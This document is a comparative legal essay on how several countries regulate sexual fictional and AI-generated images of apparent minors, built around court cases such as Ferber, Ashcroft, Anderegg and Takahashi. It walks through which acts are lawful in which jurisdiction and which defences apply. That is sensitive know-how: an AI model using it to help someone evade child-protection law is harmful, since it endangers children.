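# Sexualized fictional depictions of apparent minors: the law in different countries and the arguments about harm

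## The kinds of image and the acts the law can punish

Sexualized fictional depictions of apparent minors are sexual drawings, animations and computer-made pictures of children who do not exist. An apparent minor is a figure that looks under the legal age (18 in most of the laws discussed here), or that the maker presents as under it. Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia all punish sexual images made by abusing real children. Japan leaves most fictional drawings of this kind lawful, the United States leaves some of them lawful, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia treat them as crimes.

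### Five kinds of image

A photograph or video of a real child being abused records a crime against someone the police may be able to find. Nobody in this debate defends such images. The other kinds of image differ from them to varying degrees.

An altered image of a real child starts as an innocent picture, which someone edits by hand or with AI until it looks sexual. Even if the editor has never met the child, people who know the child can recognise them in the picture. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which defines terms used in the federal offences, covers images altered to show an "identifiable minor", meaning one whom a viewer could recognise as an actual person by face, likeness or a feature such as a birthmark. The prosecution does not have to prove who the child is.

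A photorealistic fictional image looks like a photograph but shows no existing child. British law uses the term "pseudo-photograph" for any image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made, so the term also covers many altered images. Drawn images are cartoons, comics, paintings and animations that no viewer would mistake for a photograph. The last kind shows an adult performer whom the producer dresses, poses or describes as someone under age. Witting (2020), in *Child sexual abuse in the digital era*, a legal study from Leiden University, notes that police often cannot identify the performer, so a law that allows adults to pose as teenagers may make it harder to prosecute people who film actual teenagers.

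These kinds of image can overlap or be mistaken for one another. Under the explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a British statute, a tracing of an indecent photograph counts as a photograph, so a line drawing can fall under the stricter law if the artist worked from a real picture. AI-generated images can also involve real children. The *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) from ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, point out that developers often train image systems on pictures of real children, and that investigators may take a real victim for a synthetic one. Offenders can also cause that mistake deliberately, since technology exists to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated, as the Crown Prosecution Service warns in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, its guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

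### The dispute over names

Many statutes call all or most of this material "child pornography", but a growing number of police forces and charities reject the term. ECPAT argues that "pornography" normally means sexual material made by consenting adults, often lawfully, so the word plays down the abuse and suggests that the child consented. Dąbrowska (2025), in *Terminological Developments in the Criminalization of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, traces this change in vocabulary through two decades of international and European law. The Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Criminal Code* (2024) replaced the term with "child sexual abuse and exploitation material". The change took effect on 10 October 2025. That day, Frank Caputo, a member of Parliament who had pushed for the bill, explained in CFJC Today's *Kamloops MP's push to change 'child pornography' language in Criminal Code*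 (2025) that children cannot consent and that "pornography implies consent".

Some of the resistance comes from C-Fam, a socially conservative American advocacy group. In *Definitions Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), C-Fam objects that the ECPAT guidelines apply a therapist's concern about wording to criminal law, where it does not belong. In *The Sometimes-Impenetrable Way Problems are Attempted at the UN*, it asks whether dropping the old term helps or hurts prosecutions, and admits that it is hard to tell. The risk to prosecutions looks small in Canada, because Parliament changed the label but not the offences. The concern is more reasonable for treaties, because the older agreements all define their duties using the old term.

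The new terms raise a different difficulty for fictional images. ECPAT applies "digitally generated child sexual abuse material" to comics and cartoons, and says that a hand-drawn picture can also count as abuse material. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* lists AI-generated material as a form of technology-facilitated child sexual exploitation and abuse, alongside grooming and livestreamed abuse. The word "abuse" plainly describes what a recording shows, but applying it to a cartoon assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether the cartoon wrongs any child. ECPAT argues that such images serve as tools for grooming, feed a market and teach people to tolerate the sexualisation of children. These are claims about effects, which evidence can support or undermine. Using "child sexual abuse material" only for images made by abusing or exploiting a real child leaves open whether cartoons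 wrong any child.

### Making, distributing, possessing

The law can punish making, distributing or possessing an image. The case for punishing the maker is straightforward when the image shows a real child, because making it involves abusing the child. A person can make a drawing alone, without involving a child. Distributing the drawing puts it in front of others, including people who may imitate what it depicts or show it to a child. Punishing possession is the hardest of the three to justify for fiction, because the state intrudes on a private home over something that may never have left it.

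In practice the acts overlap. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, English courts have interpreted "making" broadly enough to include downloading a picture, opening an email attachment that contains one, or watching a live stream. The courts define possession more narrowly, requiring that the accused have custody or control of the image, be able to access it, and know that they have it. Someone who has deleted a file and cannot recover it may therefore no longer possess it, so prosecutors charge them with making it instead. The courts developed these rules for photographs and pseudo-photographs.

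The Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2025) includes a separate offence of "accessing", which covers anyone who knowingly causes the material to appear before them, such as by viewing it online, even if they don't keep a copy. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison for making or distributing the material and 10 years for possessing or accessing it, whether it is a photograph or a drawing.

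Other countries do draw one, partly by choosing which acts to punish. The British offence aimed at drawings, in the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, covers possession and carries a maximum sentence of three years. Japan's obscenity law, as Witting describes it, instead bans distributing or displaying obscene things, so it does not cover a collection that its owner shows to nobody. Even in Canada, the Supreme Court in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) upheld the possession offence but read into it two exceptions for certain material that the accused had created and kept in private.

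### Three tests for fictional images

A legislature that wants to draw a line through the five kinds has roughly three places to put it.

Under a real-child requirement, an image is child pornography only if a real child was used to make it or appears in it. The law treats the wrong as one done to that child, so the offence does not cover images that involve no real child. Japan's child pornography law and the core of the American one have this requirement.

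A realism test extends the law to fictional images that a viewer could mistake for a photograph of a real child. The test in the U.S. Code is whether an ordinary person viewing the image would conclude that it shows an actual minor, and the Code expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Congress wrote this version in 2003, a year after the Supreme Court struck down a broader one that covered any image that "appears to be" of a minor. British prosecutors also apply a realism test, asking whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. A drawing that fails the test falls outside the definition of child pornography in the United States, whereas in England it falls under another offence with a lower maximum sentence.

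A depiction-based ban requires neither condition, and the figure's apparent age is enough. Canada's code covers a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. In Australia, New South Wales' *Crimes Act 1900* covers one who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child", provided that reasonable people would find the material offensive in all the circumstances. The *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* explicitly defines an image of a child to include an image of an imaginary child.

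### An age without a birth date

A depiction-based ban requires a way to decide how old an invented figure is. In English trials over photographs, the jury decides whether the person shown is under 18, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes that the judge will not admit expert evidence on the point. The person in a photograph has an actual age, which the jury may misjudge, but a drawn character's age can only be inferred from the drawing and whatever the story says. The drawing can be hard to interpret because many cartoonists give adult characters the large eyes and soft faces that viewers associate with youth.

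Suppose an artist draws a character with the face and proportions of a child, and the accompanying text gives her age as 25. A law that requires a real child would not cover the drawing, whatever the character's age, because she does not exist. The American realism test would also exclude it, because it is a cartoon. If the image could pass for a photograph, the test would depend on what an ordinary viewer would conclude from looking at it, and the text would probably count for little.

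Calling a character an adult is a weak defence under the depiction-based bans. The British act treats the figure as a child if that is the "predominant impression conveyed", even where some physical characteristics are not a child's. It also requires courts to consider the surrounding series of images when they decide whether a picture is pornographic, but has no matching requirement about age. The New South Wales wording is broader because it applies if the figure either "appears to be" or "is implied to be" a child. A childlike figure with a stated adult age falls under the first phrase, and an adult-looking figure whom the story calls a schoolchild may fall under the second. In Canada the test is what a reasonable observer would perceive, according to the summary that heads the Supreme Court of Canada's *Sharpe decision*. Under the Canadian code, a maker can plead a mistake about age only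 if they took all reasonable steps to check the performer's age and, if the performer is an adult, to avoid depicting them as under 18. A fictional character's stated age is unlikely to protect the maker if a real adult's true age does not.

Ignoring labels makes sense because one line of text could otherwise defeat the ban, but it leaves borderline cases uncertain. An artist who draws small or young-looking adults cannot know beforehand whether the ban covers a drawing, and two juries could honestly disagree about the same page.

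### Obscenity, a separate route

A drawing that is not covered by child pornography laws can still be prosecuted as obscenity, a legal category of sexual material that offends a community standard. Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* describes the two as separate exceptions to the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, and child pornography loses protection even when it is not obscene. Obscenity law does not require a real child. The U.S. Code's *18 USC 1466A* applies it to any kind of visual depiction of a minor, expressly including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

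The test for obscenity differs from country to country. American courts, as Witting explains, ask whether the work taken as a whole appeals to a prurient (unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex, whether it is patently offensive by community standards, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Japanese courts ask whether the material is sexually arousing, whether it would embarrass or shame an ordinary person, and whether it goes against accepted ideas of sexual morality, but their test has no condition about artistic value. In Britain, obscenity, in its ordinary dictionary sense, is one element of the drawn-image offence, so that section does not prohibit possessing an image of an imaginary child that is pornographic but not obscene.

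### Two reasons for punishing

Because making or keeping a wholly computer-created image does no immediate harm to a real child, Witting asks what justifies the crime, apart from the feeling that such images are immoral.

The harm principle, whose classic statement is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is the view that the state may punish conduct only to prevent harm to others. It does not automatically protect fictional images, because a picture made without hurting anyone might still lead a viewer to hurt a child, and whether such pictures do so is a question of evidence.

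Legal moralism is the view that the immorality of conduct can itself be a reason to punish it. A legal moralist can condemn a drawing without showing that it ever affected a child, but must then explain why this immoral act should be a crime when many others, such as lying to a friend, are not.

### Where five countries stand

The table gives only starting points, and every cell has exceptions. A cell marked "Crime" may not cover all three acts. Canada excuses some private material and some work with a legitimate purpose, such as art, that poses no undue risk to minors. The British offence for drawings exempts films that the official classifier has passed, and it does not apply in Scotland. Australia has both state and federal law; its column follows New South Wales and the federal definition as summarised in Armstrong Legal's *Access or Possess Child Abuse Material*, a law firm's guide.

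| Kind of image | Japan | United States | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of real abuse | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Altered image of a real child | Crime if it counts as showing an existing child | Crime if the child is identifiable | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Photorealistic fictional image | Outside the child pornography law; may be obscene | Crime by statute, within constitutional limits | Crime | Crime | Crime |
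| Drawn image | Outside the child pornography law; may be obscene | Crime if obscene | Crime if pornographic, obscene and of a listed type | Crime | Crime |
| Adult presented as a child | Outside the child pornography law; may be obscene | Generally lawful unless obscene | Unclear: real age governs photographs, impression governs other images | Crime if depicted as under 18 | Crime if apparently under 18 |

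## The United States: a real child or obscenity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", and the courts apply the same rule to the states. Films, photographs and drawings count as speech, so an American law against a fictional image has to fit one of the few categories that the Supreme Court leaves unprotected. The two relevant categories are obscenity and sexual images made with real children. The Court developed the rules for both between 1957 and 2002. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied them to AI-generated images. Its opinion, reprinted in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), reviews the Supreme Court's cases one by one.

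### Obscene films in a private home

In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it considered whether a state could punish a man for possessing obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of film in Stanley's house, and Georgia had convicted him of possessing obscene matter. The state argued that it could protect his mind from the effects of obscenity. The Court ruled that a state has no business telling a man what to read or watch when he is alone at home.

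The films were still obscene, and Georgia could still have prosecuted whoever sold them. The Court based the right to keep them at home on the privacy of the home and of a person's own thoughts, and in a 1971 case it explained that this right does not depend on whether the material itself has constitutional protection. In decisions of 1971 and 1973, it refused to recognise a right to sell obscene material, to carry it between states, or to import it even for private use.

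### How a jury decides that a picture is obscene

American courts still use the three-part obscenity test from *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene only if it appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive by community standards, and lacks serious value. The sexual conduct it shows must also be of a kind that the law specifically defines.

Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, reprint the instructions that a federal judge in Arkansas gave jurors in 2023 at the trial of their client, Eddie Seaton, over three drawn images. The judge defined a prurient interest as a "shameful or morbid" one and told jurors that material provoking only normal, healthy desires is not obscene. The judge defined community standards as what the adult community as a whole in fact accepts, not what it merely tolerates or what some group thinks it ought to accept.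 Jurors had to set aside their own reactions and ask how the average adult would see the material.

The judge told the jury to decide whether the work had serious merit by asking what a reasonable person would find, because the Supreme Court does not let local taste settle that question. Judges can also overrule a jury that calls something obscene when no reasonable reading of the law supports it, as the Supreme Court did in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974). Because jurors must weigh the whole work, the test for serious merit gives some protection to a graphic novel with a few explicit pages, but much less to a single explicit picture with no story around it.

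The obscenity test has no separate rule about age, but a figure's apparent age affects what jurors find patently offensive. A drawing that might pass if it showed two adults can be found obscene because one of them looks like a child. The verdict can also depend on where the trial takes place, since communities differ in what they accept.

### Why a real child changes the rule

New York made it a crime to use a child under sixteen in a sexual performance or to sell a recording of one, even if the recording was not obscene. The state's highest court overturned the conviction of a man who had sold two such films, reasoning that the law could also apply to medical books and educational works. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), holding that child pornography was a separate category that states could ban even when it was not obscene under the *Miller* test.

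The Court gave five reasons for denying these recordings First Amendment protection. Protecting children from sexual exploitation is an aim of "surpassing importance". A recording permanently documents what happened to the child, and each new viewer adds to the injury. Sales give people a motive to make more. Such recordings have very little value as expression. Earlier decisions had also left whole categories of speech unprotected. The first three reasons apply only if a real child was recorded.

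Eight years later, Clyde Osborne relied on *Stanley* to argue that Ohio could not punish him for keeping four sexual photographs of adolescents, which police had found in his home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court disagreed. Georgia had been trying to protect viewers' minds in *Stanley*, whereas Ohio was trying to protect the children in the photographs by destroying the market for them. The Court added that the photographs permanently recorded the abuse, and that offenders reportedly used such pictures to persuade other children to take part in sexual activity.

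Neither case involved a fictional child. By 1990 the government could punish the sale of any obscene image, and even the private possession of a sexual image made with a real child. The Court had not yet decided whether the government could punish anyone over an image that was not obscene and showed no real person.

### Four arguments the Supreme Court rejected

In 1996, Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. This included computer-made images that involved no child, which American judges call "virtual" child pornography. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult film industry, challenged the act and won in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

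The 1996 act did not require obscenity, so it could have applied to a serious film in which adult actors played teenagers, and the justices mentioned *Romeo and Juliet*. Without an obscenity requirement, the government had to rely on *Ferber*, which the Court read as a decision about how images are made. The reasons for the *Ferber* exception did not apply where nobody had used a child to make an image. The ruling left in place a separate clause on altered images of real children, which the challengers had not contested. The Court observed that such images "implicate the interests of real children".

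The government also had four arguments about indirect harm.

The government argued that offenders could show fictional images to children to groom them. The Court answered that the government cannot ban material fit for adults because it might reach children, and noted that cartoons, video games and candy can serve the same purpose. In *Osborne*, the Court had mentioned grooming as a reason to punish possession, but in addition to the injury to the children in the photographs. In 2002 the government was arguing that grooming could justify a ban without any such injury.

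The government next argued that the images whet the appetites of people attracted to children and encourage them to commit abuse. The Court replied that a "mere tendency" to encourage crime does not justify banning speech, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse that followed. The Court left the argument open, however, by saying that it would need a "significantly stronger, more direct connection", which research might one day establish or rule out.

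The government's third argument was that if fictional images circulate alongside real ones, ending the trade in real ones requires a ban on both. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if buyers treated the two as interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child when they could make the images by computer. This prediction holds only if convincing fictional images are cheap to produce and buyers do not mind that no child was involved.

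Finally, the government argued that realistic fictional images would make it too difficult to prosecute people over images of real children, because defendants could claim that a computer had made the picture. The Court replied that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech". Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result, but thought that if technology ever did defeat prosecutions over real abuse, the government might have a compelling reason to regulate some narrow class of lawful images. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, was also worried about advances in technology.

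### What Congress wrote in 2003

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Senate committee's report, quoted in Hall and Carpenter's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), described the bill as an attempt to work within that decision rather than challenge it.

The act put the realism test into section 2256(8) of the federal criminal code, so a computer-made image counts as child pornography only if it is "indistinguishable" from one of a real minor. The prosecution can make its case by showing that the image passes for a photograph of a real child, but the defendant has a complete defence if they prove that nobody used an actual minor to produce it.

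That arrangement helps prosecutors with the problem of proof, but it has a constitutional weakness. In 2002 the Court warned of serious difficulties in making defendants prove that their own speech is lawful, and someone who downloaded a picture from a stranger may have no idea how it was made. The Senate committee was not much troubled by this, because it found that making realistic images entirely by computer was prohibitively expensive and would stay so for the foreseeable future. On that assumption, almost every convincing image showed a real child. The same finding means that the Supreme Court's reply about the market was untested at the time, since nobody could yet buy the cheap substitute the Court imagined. Seaton's lawyers point out in their petition that such images are now cheap and easy to make.

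Section 1466A, the act's other main provision, applies to drawings. Under it, knowingly making, distributing or receiving an obscene picture of a minor in sexually explicit conduct is a crime, as is keeping one in order to distribute it. A parallel subsection punishes simple possession. The minor does not have to exist. Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries the same penalties as the equivalent offence with real child sexual abuse material, which for a first offence are five to twenty years in prison. Simple possession has no minimum for a first offence, and the usual maximum is ten years.

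Congress also wrote a second version of each offence that does not use the word "obscene". It covers images that appear to show a minor in certain sexual acts and that lack serious value. Lack of value is only one of *Miller*'s three conditions, so this version was always likely to conflict with the 2002 decision.

### Drawings in court

Federal prosecutors in Iowa charged Christopher Handley, a collector of manga (Japanese comics), over books he had ordered from Japan. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), the district judge held that the provisions without an obscenity requirement were unconstitutional because they let a jury convict without applying the whole *Miller* test. He allowed the charges that did require obscenity to go ahead. Handley pleaded guilty in 2009 and received a six-month sentence. No jury decided whether his comics were obscene, so the case gives other collectors little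 guidance about what counts as obscene.

Dwight Whorley had a weaker claim to privacy. He used a public computer at a state employment office in Virginia to receive twenty Japanese cartoons. A jury convicted him under section 1466A for the cartoons, and also convicted him over photographs of real children. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, upheld the cartoon convictions. It held that section 1466A does not require the children depicted to exist. It also held that *Stanley* did not protect him, because he was charged with moving obscene material through channels of commerce, which Congress may regulate, rather than with keeping it.

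Seaton's case is the most recent of the three and shows the difference between the two exceptions most clearly, because one jury had to apply both. Officers searching his computer found three anime images of boys with an adult woman, along with many deleted images of real children. In 2023, a jury in Arkansas convicted him of receiving the drawings and of possessing the other images. The judge had told jurors that the minors in the possession charge must actually exist, "unlike count one", which covered the drawings.

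Seaton argued on appeal to the Eighth Circuit that punishing him for the drawings was unconstitutional because they showed no real child. On 24 October 2025, three judges rejected the argument in an unpublished opinion, which Hall and Carpenter include in their appendix. The judges wrote that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children in them are real or fictional. They said the 2002 decision did not apply because the law in that case had not required the images to be obscene. They also found that a reasonable jury could call Seaton's images obscene and distinguish them from the books and films he had offered for comparison.

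In their petition to the Supreme Court, dated 5 March 2026, Hall and Carpenter argue that Congress used section 1466A to get around its inability to punish fictional images as child pornography. They say Congress relabelled the images as obscenity and attached the same penalties, knowing that most juries would find almost any such image obscene. They also argue that a rough cartoon, drawn from imagination and impossible to mistake for a photograph, cannot be obscene when no child was involved.

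The criticism of the sentences is persuasive, because they treat a drawing like a recording of abuse, although the reasons the Court gave in *Ferber* for treating such recordings with special severity do not apply to drawings. The argument that obscenity needs a victim is much weaker. American obscenity law has never required one, and if it did, every obscene film of consenting adults would be lawful. To accept the argument, the Supreme Court would have to rethink obscenity in general or treat drawings as a special case.

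The petition also describes the charge over the drawings as possession, but the jury convicted Seaton of receiving them. If he had been charged only with possessing them at home, he could have relied on *Stanley*. Sauer (2026), in *Waiver*, told the Court on 27 March that the government would not respond to the petition unless the justices asked it to. SCOTUSgate's *Recent Activity* (2026) shows that the clerk listed the case for the justices' private conference on 17 April.

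### Anderegg and the images on a laptop

In October 2023 a social media company reported that a user had sent what looked like AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and searched his home. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a case summary for law students, they found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his devices, many of them sexual images of children. The government says he made photorealistic ones on his own laptop, and concedes that none of the images in the charges shows an actual child or can be linked to one.

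A grand jury charged Anderegg on four counts: producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing them. Prosecutors probably relied on obscenity because the ordinary child pornography statute would have given him a complete defence, which Congress wrote in 2003, and the government had already admitted the fact he would need to prove.

Anderegg asked the district court to throw out the charges. The judge dismissed the possession count, citing *Stanley*, and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 a three-judge Seventh Circuit panel unanimously upheld the dismissal. In the text of the opinion on Law.co, Judge John Lee first addresses two arguments that *Stanley* did not apply.

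The government first argued that the charge concerned more than possession because Section 1466A requires a link to interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that link by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded the software from the internet. Lee answered that the requirement exists mainly to give Congress the power to legislate and has no bearing on what makes the conduct wrong. Stanley's own reels of film had almost certainly crossed a state line too. The Supreme Court decisions that narrowed *Stanley* all concerned moving or supplying obscene material, whereas prosecutors had admitted at the hearing that on this count they would rely only on what Anderegg kept at home.

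Prosecutors also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material showing adults. They cited *United States v. Williams* (2008), in which the Supreme Court remarked that the government may not punish the mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". Lee read this remark as a summary of the difference between *Stanley* and *Osborne*, not as a new limit. He wrote that the decision in *Stanley* was based on where the films were, not on what they showed.

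The harder question was whether fictional images of children should instead fall under *Osborne*, which would let the government punish possession even at home. A footnote in *Stanley* allowed that compelling reasons might override the right to private possession for some kinds of material. The government gave four main reasons: grooming, the normalising of abuse, the market for real images, and the difficulty of proof. It also argued that police would waste time searching for children who do not exist. Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the four main arguments in 2002, and that a lower court could not overrule it on the ground that technology had improved.

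Lee accepted that offenders use obscene images to groom children, and he noted that realistic fictional images might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Court had in mind in 2002. But the Court had asked for a stronger connection between fictional images and abuse, and Lee found that the government had largely repeated its brief from the earlier case. He looked quickly at the research himself and found it inconclusive.

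This reasoning has a gap, because two of the 2002 decision's answers depended on the images not being obscene. The Court had said that the government may not ban speech "fit for adults" to protect children, or suppress lawful speech to make it easier to catch unlawful speech. Obscene images are not lawful speech, so these answers apply to them less neatly than the opinion suggests. The government did argue this distinction. The best reply is that *Stanley* protects a person at home even when the material itself is unprotected, and that the government still had to give a compelling reason for going further. The decision's answers about weak evidence and the market apply equally to obscene images.

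The ruling is narrow. It declares the possession offence unconstitutional only as applied to what Anderegg allegedly did, so the provision stays in force. It binds federal courts only in Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), a campaign group's summary, notes that the protection covers only images that do not depict a particular child. A person who used AI to alter a photograph of a real child could not rely on it. The dismissal also left in place the production, distribution and transfer counts against Anderegg.

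Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He cited Thomas's and O'Connor's 2002 warnings and wrote that, according to some experts, what they foresaw may now be happening. He also raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of images of real abuse in a major dataset used to train image generators, so demand for AI images might increase demand for real ones to train on. This is the kind of market harm that concerned the Court in *Osborne*. The record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to test the argument.

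### State laws on drawings and AI images

Most sex crime prosecutions in the United States take place in state courts, and the states have been writing their own laws. Texas Senate Bill 20, in force since 1 September 2025, makes it a felony to possess, view or promote obscene visual material that appears to show a child under eighteen. It covers images of actual children, cartoons, animations and AI-generated images.

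The Texas statute covers only obscene material, so a challenge like the one that succeeded in 2002 would probably fail. Someone prosecuted only for keeping a drawing at home would have a much better chance of challenging the law's use against them. *Stanley*, which concerned a Georgia law, also binds Texas and seems to forbid punishing private possession. The Seventh Circuit's decision does not bind Texas courts, but a defendant there could borrow its reasoning. No court has yet ruled on the point, so collectors in Texas still face a statute that punishes private possession.

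A state that dropped the obscenity requirement would find a ban on drawings harder to defend. It would have to rely on the arguments that the Supreme Court rejected in 2002 or offer new evidence.

### One drawing, four acts

Suppose an artist in Wisconsin draws a sexual picture of a childlike character on a tablet, without using a photograph or a real child as a model. She emails it to a friend in Arkansas, and each keeps a copy at home.

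Whether the four acts are legal depends first on whether the drawing is obscene. If it is not, all four are lawful under federal law, because the definition of child pornography excludes drawings and the constitutional part of section 1466A requires obscenity. If the drawing belongs to a long and serious comic, the artist can reasonably argue that it is not obscene. If it stands alone and shows explicit conduct, she would probably lose. The analysis that follows assumes that a jury would find the drawing obscene.

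Making the drawing is then a federal crime, even if she never shows it to anyone. Prosecutors can easily prove the required link to commerce, because it is enough that her tablet came from another state or from abroad. She could argue that a right to keep an obscene picture at home means little without a right to make one there. But the district court refused to dismiss the production charge against Anderegg, who had likewise made his images on his own laptop. The government appealed only the decision on possession, so the Seventh Circuit did not rule on production.

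Sending it is the clearest offence of the four. Since 1971, the Supreme Court has refused to extend *Stanley* to people who supply obscene material to others, and it makes no difference that the artist charges nothing or that her friend asked for it. Prosecutors can generally bring such a case where the email was sent or where it arrived, so a jury in Arkansas may decide what the community accepts.

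The friend commits the offence of receiving if he knows what he is getting. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Arkansas, upheld Seaton's conviction on that charge. Because the statute requires knowledge, someone who opens an unexpected attachment and deletes it has a defence that a friend who asked for the picture lacks.

Only keeping the picture at home has strong constitutional protection. The artist can cite the *Anderegg* ruling, which binds federal courts in Wisconsin, but the friend would have to rely on *Stanley* directly. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit rejected a broad challenge to the possession offence, which is different from a challenge based on one person's conduct at home. The protection weakens once either of them takes the picture out of the house, and a copy on a company's server is harder to defend than one on a laptop at home. Even if the friend wins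 on possession, prosecutors can charge him with receiving the same drawing, an offence with a five-year minimum sentence.

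## Japan: an existing child, and a separate law of obscenity

If the artist from Wisconsin lived in Osaka and her friend in Tokyo, all four acts would probably be lawful. Japan's child pornography law would not cover her drawing, because the child in it does not exist. The obscenity law would probably not apply either, because one email to one friend is not distribution to the public. Her legal risk would begin if she sold the drawing in a book. Even then, the court would mainly consider how explicit the drawing was, not how old the character looked.

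### Whose rights the 1999 law protects

Japan's parliament passed the child pornography law in 1999. Its stated purpose, in the government's English translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Act on Regulation and Punishment of Acts Relating to Child Prostitution*, 1999), is to protect the rights of children, which sexual exploitation and abuse seriously infringe. The law defines a child as "a person under 18 years of age" and child pornography as a photograph, an electronic record or any other medium that depicts a child in one of three kinds of sexual image. Because the definition includes "any other medium", even a painting can qualify if it shows a real child.

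The definition does not state that the child must exist, but other parts of the Act make sense only for a real child, not a character in a comic. Welfare offices and other authorities must provide counselling, and shelter where necessary, to children harmed by being depicted. The press must not publish details that identify a child involved in a case.

Giving child pornography to another person carries up to three years in prison, and giving it to many people or displaying it in public carries up to five. The Act also includes a warning to officials not to improperly restrict research, the press or artistic work.

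The reasoning resembles the US Supreme Court's in *Ferber*, which also rested on what happens to the child in the picture. Japan, however, has no realism test.

### Possession becomes a crime and manga stays out

Until 2014, a person in Japan could lawfully keep sexual images of real children if they did not intend to supply them to anyone. The 2014 amendment made it a crime to possess them "for the purpose of satisfying one's sexual curiosity", punishable by up to one year in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. The offence covers only people who clearly obtained the images voluntarily, so someone who receives an unwanted file does not commit it. Parliament delayed the penalty for a year, which gave owners time to destroy the images.

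The same amendment narrowed the definition, which had covered any sexually arousing picture of a naked or partly naked child. Parliament added that the picture must also exhibit or emphasise sexual parts of the body, presumably so that the new offence would not apply to parents with ordinary family photographs.

The Liberal Democratic Party and its allies had introduced a bill in 2013 with a review clause that covered manga, anime and computer graphics resembling child pornography. According to a summary of the bill, *「児童ポルノ禁止法」一部改正法案の概要* (2013), the government was to study whether such material was connected with acts that infringe children's rights. About three years later it was to review the law and take any necessary measures. The review clause in the final Act covers only technology for blocking web pages.

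Noppe, writing for a fan organisation that opposes such bans, reports in *The censorship problems faced by anime and manga fans* that the change followed protests by publishers, artists, fans and free speech campaigners. Opponents had reason to see the proposed study as a first step towards a ban. But defeating it also gave child-protection groups a fair complaint, because defenders of manga often argue that nobody has shown a link between drawings and abuse, and Parliament had dropped a plan to look for one.

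The exclusion also has a legal reason, apart from lobbying. The Act exists to protect children's rights, so a ban on drawings would need either evidence that the drawings infringe those rights or a new purpose for the law.

### Images from 2009, photographs from the 1980s

The most important case on the meaning of "child" involved Akashi Takahashi, a graphic designer from Gifu. He made computer images of undressed girls in 2009 and later sold them online to three people for a total of 4,410 yen. The Japan Times (2016) reported that his conviction was the first of its kind for computer graphics. A Tokyo District Court judge concluded from the technical quality of the images that Takahashi had worked from photographs.

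IBTimes UK, quoting the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, reports that the court asked whether ordinary people would recognise the face and other main features as a faithful depiction of an actual child. Only three images met that test. Takahashi received a suspended one-year prison sentence and a fine of 300,000 yen.

In January 2017 the Tokyo High Court removed the prison sentence, kept the fine at the same amount, and acquitted him of supplying one of the collections (*平成２８年（う）第８７２号*, 2017). The presiding judge accepted that a computer image can be child pornography when it faithfully shows a recognisable real child. He added that these source pictures were so old that the images presumably infringed no child's rights (Sherman, *Japan's 1st CG Child 'Pornography' Defendant Sentenced to 300,000-Yen Fine After Appeal*, 2017).

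Takahashi appealed again, and in January 2020 five justices of the Supreme Court of Japan unanimously upheld the conviction (*2017 (A) 242*). They ruled that child pornography means an image of "a child who is real", which excludes images of children who are not real. The three source photographs showed a real person under 18. They came from books first published between 1982 and 1984, so that person was at least in their mid-twenties when Takahashi made his images. His lawyers argued that the person had to be under 18 at that time, but the justices held that it was enough for the image to show the person as a child.

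Justice Atsushi Yamaguchi explained why in a separate opinion. He wrote that recording a sexual image of a real child is itself exploitation, and that showing the image to others can exploit the child further. The law protects a child's interest in not being exploited in this way, and that interest still deserves protection after the child turns 18. His view is hard to reconcile with the appeal judge's remark about old photographs, and it is more convincing, because a woman of forty can still suffer when strangers circulate sexual images of her as a girl.

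The ruling reads "existing" broadly. The child may have since grown up, the maker may never have met them, and software may have produced the entire final image. But the image must still be based on an actual person. If Takahashi had invented the same three figures, he would have committed no offence under the 1999 Act, however lifelike they looked.

### A real face on an invented body

Takahashi's source photographs already showed an undressed child. The AI-altered images that now worry Japanese schools usually start from a class photograph or a yearbook, and the software generates the body. It is harder to say whether such a picture depicts an existing child, because only the face belongs to a real person. Yamaguchi's opinion supports both answers, since the child becomes a target of sexual exploitation but nobody recorded a sexual image of them.

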